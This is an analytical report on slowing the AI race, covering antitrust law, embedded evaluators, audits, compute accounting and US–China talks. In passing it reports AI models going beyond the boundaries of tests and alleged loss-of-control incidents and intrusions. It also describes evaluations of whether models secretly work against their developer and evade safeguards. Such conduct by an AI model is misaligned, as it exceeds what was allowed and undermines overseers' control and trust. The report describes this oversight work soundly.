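In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had pledged to do in September. He also wrote that the White House Accord advocated similar steps. This overstates the similarity, because a company can satisfy the accord with an outside auditor who visits occasionally and has far less access than an employee.

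He then proposed five principles for legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Unlike any of the year's joint texts, the last two would restrict how fast companies develop AI. All five principles are proposals to lawmakers and don't bind anyone yet. Anthropic said it had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped "to formalize" them over time. Until it does, a rival can't be sure which of these steps Anthropic would keep under pressure.

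In the same essay, Amodei described a way to raise standards without any agreement. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In 2017 Shahar Avin had likewise expected that researchers could hold their employers to good conduct because they were scarce. Amodei's account is plausible, but he gave no example that an outsider could check. The method also works best for practices that attract recruits and place little burden on the company, whereas a company that slows down could lose its lead.

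He acknowledged that staying ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he added that a company can still influence its rivals to some extent when it isn't the leader. The blogger thezvi argues from this, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company has less reason to race for first if it can raise standards from second place. The strength of this objection depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling behind, which nobody has measured.

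## Does competition law allow such agreements?

AI developers that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. It exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less at their customers' expense, and an agreement not to race can look like that. If Congress limited the pace of development instead, the limit would bind every American developer without any agreement between them.

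### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts condemn some agreements outright ("per se"), including those that fix prices, divide markets, rig bids or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

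Courts treat limits on output strictly because such limits work much like price fixing. Suppose customers pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and competition brings them a better model every three months. If all the developers agree to release one every six months instead, customers pay the same for less and can't get a better deal by switching to a rival.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union draws a similar line between agreements whose object is to restrict competition and those that regulators must judge by their effects. Among others, it forbids agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely describes pacing. An agreement can still qualify for an exception if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial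 competition. Companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify, and can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

Authorities have applied these rules to the pace of innovation. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both cases concerned technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology that may endanger it. But the cases show that an agreement about technical progress can be illegal even if nobody discusses prices.

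### Is safety a defence?

The leading American decision is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for work on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work on buildings and bridges, which is very close to the argument for race avoidance. The Supreme Court rejected the society's argument. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, while Congress decides whether competition in a particular industry is good for the public.

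Developers can still argue that a safety agreement improves competition. A common test, for example, might help customers compare products and choose the safer one. A court can weigh that benefit, but it would find it much harder to count a benefit to people who never buy the product, such as a lower risk that an AI system causes a catastrophe. The defence is therefore weakest when an agreement aims to prevent harm to the wider public, which is the main reason for developers to cooperate.

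Experts disagree about how much cooperation this allows. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust specialists to a question about agreements to slow AI. Several thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. One objected that the 1978 decision arguably ruled out weighing competitive harm against safety, and that agencies lack the expertise to do so.

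European judges have been a little more flexible. In *Wouters* (2002) the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because it protected the proper practice of law. But in 2023 the court held that this reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Developers who agreed to slow down would probably have to rely on the exception in Article 101 and show that consumers gained from the delay.

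### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

No court has yet ruled on an agreement of this kind between AI developers, so the table is a prediction from older cases.

| Agreement | How an American court would probably treat it | Main legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Weigh its effects, and usually allow it | The talks spread to release dates and training plans |
| A common testing standard | Weigh its effects | The leaders write tests that keep a rival out |
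| A joint delay of releases until tests are passed | Uncertain | Companies hold back finished products together |
| A joint cap on training | Possibly condemn it outright | The cap directly limits what companies develop |

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, made an early systematic study of this question, mainly under EU law. They found tensions between competition law and proposals for cooperation, but argued that designing the proposals carefully could reduce many of these tensions. A pledge like OpenAI's to stop competing with a rival and assist it is a hard case, because it would take a competitor out of the market.

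**Sharing safety research.** The two US antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this assurance covered technical details, such as the signs of an attack and defences against it. It did not extend to exchanging prices, costs, output or strategic plans.

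Most of the information that members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share in 2025 resembles the first kind. A warning about a dangerous capability carries more legal risk, since rivals may learn from it how good an unreleased model is. Members could reduce this risk by describing the danger and the defence without saying when they plan to release the model.

Sharing can also harm companies outside the group. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral notes that members share sensitive technical information and get access to a model that others can't use, and cites an argument that this could violate Section 1. Anthropic has an obvious safety reason to restrict a model that is good at finding flaws, so the legal question would be whether its criteria for choosing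 members fit that reason.

**A common testing standard.** Courts usually accept technical standards, but they look closely at who controls them. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for a letter about its boiler safety code. The letter implied that one company's safety device was dangerous, and an executive of a competing manufacturer had helped produce it through his position on one of the society's committees.

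In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic pipe, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to protect the steel makers from antitrust liability. It thought private safety standards could bring benefits if they were based on expert judgment and set through a procedure that kept interested companies from biasing the result.

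The European Commission's guidelines give standards a safe harbour if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms. The third condition is a problem for race avoidance, which works only if rivals comply. A binding standard isn't automatically illegal, but the companies would have to defend its effects.

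The wording of an agreement to delay release matters a lot. In the example from the start of this report, company A finishes its tests in month 12 and company B in month 13. If each promises not to release a model before that model passes, A can release in month 12 and both have a reason to pass quickly. If both promise to wait until everybody has passed, A has to hold back a tested product for a month. The second promise removes A's lead and makes customers wait, without making A's model any safer.

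*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes something in between. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They all study the danger, add precautions and resume once they meet a safety threshold. This could give them more time than separate tests would, because a capability that appears in one company's model may soon appear in another's. But it also pauses work at companies whose own models haven't failed a test, and Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle.

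"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of its scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together, let a single auditor test all their models, or pause because a law requires it. The joint pause and the shared auditor carry the most antitrust risk, because both rest on an agreement between competitors. The legal requirement carries the least, since each company would be obeying the law.

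**A joint cap on training.** According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that coordination could cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The firm warns that a court that sees such a limit as a bare restriction of output is unlikely to accept a safety justification for it. Developers would run much less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each decided its own timetable.

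The companies could argue that training is a step towards a product, not a sale, and judges often hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement outright. But to win under the rule of reason, they would have to show that the cap benefits competition, when its purpose is to reduce it. If the agreement were illegal, they also couldn't ask a court to enforce it, so they would depend on threats such as renewed racing.

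### Slowing down without an agreement

Section 1 covers only agreements, so antitrust law lets a company slow down alone for any reason. In November, for example, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei and Altman in September to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed permission. In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies already had commercial reasons to be careful, including the risk of lawsuits over harmful products and customers' demand for predictable ones. He was right that each company can lawfully slow down on its own. But he also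 wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law may forbid such an agreement, which would be harder to defend if the two companies have a duopoly, as he claimed.

Companies can also respond to each other without agreeing. American courts don't treat it as a conspiracy when rivals merely watch one another and independently do the same thing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers can set their pace this way, each matching the speed it observes in the other. But a rival's progress is hard to see, and developers who arranged for an evaluator to pass on their training plans would be exchanging sensitive information.

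A recent case suggests that rivals risk an antitrust lawsuit if they share private data through a third party. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casinos accused of fixing room rates through shared software. The judges gave weight to the allegation that the casinos had exchanged private data through the software. A year earlier, another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas casinos. An evaluator that told the public only whether an AI company had kept its published promises would be easier to defend than one that gave rivals details of the company's plans.

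Six days after Amodei's essay of September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this makes their subscriptions worth less. They cite as evidence the essay, the other leaders' supportive replies on the same day and the employees' letter of July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

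The suit looks weak on the public evidence. The leaders endorsed pacing, but nobody announced an agreed speed. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. The Legal 500 reports that in a case about Google's search agreements, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that better search options would have existed without the agreements. Subscribers might likewise need to show which better models they would have had. But private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so even a small chance of defeat may make company lawyers cautious. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December.

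### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the problem in his essay, which asked the government to mediate "or at least enable" talks between laboratories and to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks and needed no waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he pointed to airlines, which have long cooperated on safety.

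The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because Lehane was talking about current work on safety, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes as apparently separate from any agreement to slow development. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate their pace. Lehane is probably right about the first two agreements in the table, and Amodei has good reason to worry about the last two.

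Antitrust officials were unsympathetic to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which sounded to him like "moat digging", an attempt to keep challengers out. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing law was enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq reports that the division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern, and that the department was considering new guidance.

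Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned agreement, through a procedure called business review. A favourable letter offers some reassurance, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One existing law applies the rule of reason to joint research ventures and limits damages if the partners notify the government. Another, the Defense Production Act, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, with antitrust protection and official supervision.

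General guidance has been missing for longer, since the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. According to aicentral, they began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. Ferguson complained that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's mid-November survey, specialists were still calling for guidance on AI safety, and most opposed an exemption.

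The FTC is separately investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios described the investigation in September as an inquiry into AI safety. It began before Amodei published his essay calling for pacing, so the essay can't have prompted it. Nothing public shows that the investigation concerns coordination between the companies.

US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. This would protect the safest of the four agreements but not a joint cap on training. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption stayed in the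 bill. Even if it did, it was not yet law at the end of November, when lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Some AI companies seem to have asked for much more. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. An exemption that broad would permit useful restraint, but it could also protect an agreement that did little for safety.

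Regulation would make an exemption from competition law unnecessary. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require developers of the largest models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification. By November Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to add audits of AI that helps build new AI. Her party had just won majorities in both chambers, and she might proceed without her Republican co-author. The bill as reported would give developers common duties but would not limit how fast they develop AI.

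### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Ferguson's remark about moats reflects a wider objection that leading companies want safety rules because the rules would keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the large American laboratories of forming a cartel, also asked "who gets to participate" in writing the rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, complained in 2023 that large technology companies use their influence in Washington to preserve monopolies. The writer Cory Doctorow has long argued that concentrated industries capture their regulators more easily because a handful of companies can agree on what to ask for.

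Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that if Anthropic admits evaluators and then asks the state to require the same of everyone, it raises its rivals' costs. The newspaper compares this to "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's name for alliances between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it. Baptists wanted bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans because they sold alcohol illegally. In AI, the newspaper argues, the same company both supports the rule on principle and profits from it.

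Compliance costs can favour large companies. If testing costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a developer that brings in $50 billion a year and 10% at one that brings in $500 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that such burdens would stop new companies from growing.

But a company can profit from a rule that is also worth having. Drug companies benefit when regulators keep competitors' untested drugs off the market, and so do patients. The effect on competition also depends on the rule. A cap on the most powerful training runs would bind the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up. Requiring expensive tests for every model would instead favor the leaders. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by tying duties to what a system can do, with the lightest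 duties for companies that only use other developers' tools.

A standards body could be designed to meet much of the objection. Open membership would give Cohere and smaller developers a say, but it wasn't enough in *Allied Tube*, where the steel makers won the vote by bringing in new members. The body would also need voting rules that stop any group of companies from controlling the result. Published criteria would let a rejected developer see which test it failed and appeal, and would make it harder to write a test around one company's product.

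The people who apply the tests need to be independent too. Sacks and The American Conservative both object that METR has close ties to Anthropic, and the magazine reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. Even if METR's judgments are sound, rivals are unlikely to trust an evaluator they think is close to a competitor. A rule like the one that keeps FINRA's public governors independent of its members would help.

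Public oversight matters most for the riskier agreements. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let stockbrokers fix their commissions, which would normally clearly violate the Sherman Act, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates and the SEC had used it. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in September would have no such supervisor. It could probably publish tests and certify auditors under ordinary antitrust law, but if it told its members how fast to develop AI, it could not claim similar protection.

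## How can an agreement deal with cheating and with outsiders?

Even a legal agreement between AI developers can fail if a member cheats, or if a company that never joined overtakes the members while they hold back. To catch cheating, members need a way to see what happens inside one another's companies. The harm an outsider can do depends on how far behind it is and whether anyone can make it follow the same rules.

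### What would a rival need to see?

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how a developer could know that its competitors were not cutting corners. They wanted companies to make verifiable claims, which outsiders can test against evidence. For example, "We tested this model for six weeks before anyone used it" could be a verifiable claim if an outsider can see the records. To support such claims, they proposed methods including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared incident reports and precise measurement of computing power. Companies now use most of these methods in some form, but they work much better for some kinds of information than for others.

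| What a rival would want to know | What outsiders can check today | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Results of safety tests | Testers can run their own tests on released models, and on some models before release | Bad results that the company kept to itself |
| Training runs | A few evaluators can examine selected runs | Runs outside the agreed scope |
| Use of unreleased models inside the company | Evaluators with employee-like access can follow it | The same activity at companies that admit nobody |
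| Staff who work on safety | Mostly the company's own figures | Whom the company counts |
| Computing power spent on safety | Mostly the company's own figures | What the company counts as safety work |

Test results are the easiest to check without exposing trade secrets, because a tester can get them by questioning the model, without knowing how the company built it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the tester doesn't need permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, both done without DeepSeek's involvement.

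Training runs are harder to check than finished models, because their size, timing and methods are what a competitor would most like to copy. A testing standard is therefore easier to enforce than a limit on the pace of development. Members can test one another's models against a standard, but to enforce a limit on pace they need to know about work that has not yet produced a model.

A developer's released models can lag behind its internal ones. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, GPT-5 wasn't available during the testing period. By the time the companies published their results on 27 August, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, so the results covered models that had already been replaced.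 If the companies had been relying on those tests to enforce a pacing agreement, each could have built a new model before the other noticed.

Independent testers often see more than rivals do. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given some of them early versions of its models before release. But a company can use a powerful model internally long before it plans a release, and METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release does not adequately manage the risk.

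### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could watch a model from training onwards. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

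Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

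| Tier | What evaluators can examine | Can they publish freely? |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | A narrow question | No, Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | Yes, apart from redactions that they can challenge in public |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee can | Much as in the second tier |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly when it disagrees with one. A rival then knows that something is missing and that the evaluator thinks it matters. Withholding the architecture protects valuable secrets and does little to weaken most safety checks, though it may make it harder for METR to judge how fast Anthropic's methods are improving.

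OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
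- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI has promised four firms "deep access" to its systems, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The evaluators can't see the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a rival would most need to know.

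Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also thought the company had retreated from its promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already committed the company to much more. The researchers may judge OpenAI harshly because it fired them, but the projects' short terms and narrow scope support their complaint. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access.

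Publication is also more restricted than at Anthropic. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't learn from Transluce about the models that matter most in a hidden race. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI can also limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property.

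### Who pays the evaluator, and who reads the report?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But even an evaluator that doesn't rely on AI companies for money needs their permission for access. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary of its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

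METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. For that reason, it let them withdraw from the exercise without public notice, rarely fought over redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims. A company's rivals can't tell from the report what was omitted to preserve the relationship.

Accenture has closer commercial ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic before Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator, and that Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work. The article says each company expects to invest $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which is not a fee from one to the other. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing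 other significant business with it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* puts the number of signatories at more than 200.

To prevent leaks, one measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder to carry secrets across, but also harder to compare the two companies, which is the purpose of a common standard. The evaluator also becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) describes protections such as hardware login keys and limits on which transcripts each researcher can read. Earlier in the year, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

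The size of an inspection team also matters. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of practice. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they would probably need luck to find a training run that managers wanted to hide from them.

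To help avoid a race, evaluators would ideally report to a body that all the members trust, but no such body exists yet. Evaluators currently write for the company and the public, so a rival learns about a breach only if it falls within an agreed project and isn't redacted.

### Audits, incidents, employees and computers

An outside audit usually demands less of a company than an embedded evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between an assessor who checks how the developer ran its own tests and one who applies independent methods. Checking the developer's work is cheaper and exposes fewer secrets, but an auditor may miss evidence the company left out.

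METR's review of how far AI is automating research at Anthropic, part of the company's February 2026 risk report, is among the closest things to a check on a developer's pace. METR saw the draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with that material can tell whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but would need broader access to tell whether another team had contrary evidence. METR (2025) names a standard, AEF-1, for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, which gives auditors the beginnings of a common method.

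Incident reports have a different weakness, because the company often decides what counts as an incident and how to describe it. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified cases in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that number yet, but if it is even roughly right, the public had heard about only a small share of the incidents.

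People can also dispute what an incident means. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' intrusions were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, not misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. Even complete and honest incident reports would reveal only accidents, so a company that raced in secret without an accident would have nothing to report.

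Employees are more likely to know about a secret race, but they can expose it only if they are free to speak. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, OpenAI removed clauses in May 2024 that required employees to remain silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. California's SB-53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The law may not cover cases like that of the three researchers OpenAI fired, apparently for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, the researchers' colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. METR's proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff would help.

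A whistleblower also needs something definite to report. An engineer who knows that a training run started before the required test has evidence of a breach, rather than just an opinion that the company is moving "too fast". A clear standard would therefore make employees more useful as a check, even if nothing else changed.

Computing power looks easier to measure than safety, because chips and electricity are physical things, but it is hard to tell what the chips were used for. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, later claimed that the company hadn't kept the promise, and outsiders had no figures to check this. Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20%, but this version covered safety work across the company, not just that team's work.

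Better meters would settle only part of such a dispute. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could honestly count that work as either safety or product development. A limit on total computing power would avoid this question, but a company whose methods improved could still advance faster without using more chips.

### How long can the signatories wait?

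Even if all the members keep their word, they can slow down only until outsiders catch up, unless they are willing to lose the lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the gap for open models at four to eight months.

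These figures were about a year old by December 2026, so the gap may have changed. They also depend on the choice of tests and compare only released models. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their best models, the true lead is larger than the published one.

If outsiders advance at full speed and the members at a fraction v of it, outsiders close a lead of L months after L/(1 − v) months. The estimates then imply the following limits:

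| Lead at the start | Members stop completely | Members go at half speed | Members go at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

A moderate slowdown can therefore last much longer than a pause. However, the table makes the important assumption that outsiders would advance just as fast if the members had never existed.

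Suppose the leading developers would reach a dangerous capability in month 6 and outsiders would reach it in month 10. If the leaders pause for six months, they reach it in month 12. Outsiders who progress independently still reach it in month 10. The pause therefore puts the leaders two months behind instead of four months ahead, and it delays the danger by four months instead of six.

Now suppose the outsiders depend entirely on copying the leaders. They catch up with the leaders' existing models in month 4, but then have nothing new to copy. When the leaders resume, the outsiders again follow four months behind and reach the dangerous capability in month 16, six months later than they would have without the pause.

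| Outsiders' speed once they have nothing to copy | Leaders arrive | Outsiders arrive | Danger postponed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Month 12 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Half speed | Month 12 | Month 16 | 6 months |
| No progress | Month 12 | Month 16 | 6 months |

In this example, the outsiders finish first only if they can keep up more than three-quarters of their usual speed on their own. Nobody knows the real figure. It isn't zero, because Chinese developers do original research. But they also learn from published work and from the outputs of American models, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race. Better security would therefore let members wait longer without being overtaken.

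### Does slowing down hand the lead to China?

The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and Trump has said that he doesn't want the United States to share its lead. Vice President JD Vance put the argument about outsiders most directly in an interview with The New York Times in May 2025. Asked whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could then be at the mercy of Chinese AI.

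The argument holds only if China is close behind, willing to continue, and likely to gain a lasting advantage from winning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, offers some support for the first two conditions. He argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. AI companies make similar arguments. The critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* cites Anthropic's remark, after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".

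DeepSeek's release of its V3.2 model in December 2025 gave this argument some support. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention in the model's documentation of safety testing before release, although DeepSeek may have tested the model without reporting it. An open-weight model like V3.2 can't be recalled once it is released, and anyone can remove its safeguards. The article concedes that such conduct strengthens the case for American companies to cut corners too, since a dangerous model would exist whatever they did, but concludes that it makes international agreements more urgent.

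Vance's objection about China may justify rejecting a long pause, but it is a weak argument against a safety standard. If American companies lead by seven months and each new model must spend two extra months in testing, their lead falls to five months and then stays there, because companies can work on the next model while testing the current one. A year's pause would erase their lead over an independent rival.

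In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it makes each side feel insecure, discourages cooperation and may start the race it describes. In an assurance game, a country that keeps announcing that it intends to win gives the other less reason to hold back.

That objection was probably stronger in 2018, earlier in the competition. By 2026, companies in both countries had invested heavily in competing, and they would still have their chips and investors if the vocabulary changed. A change in vocabulary could still affect whether each government believes the other is willing to stop, which is the part of the argument Vance was unsure about.

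Governments can also bind companies that a private agreement can't reach. The American and Chinese governments could each impose a standard on their own developers, which would cover most of the companies near the frontier. Neither could be sure, though, that the other was enforcing its rules. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat might deter cheating, but a false alarm could start a conflict much worse than an AI race.

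An agreement's success also depends on what each side expects to lose. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to think that good outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. This is more a judgment than a finding, but it is consistent with the effect of lower enmity in the Oxford model.

### What has the US–China dialogue produced?

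On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides would meet for the talks by November. The two official texts, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. China's foreign ministry says it respects the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

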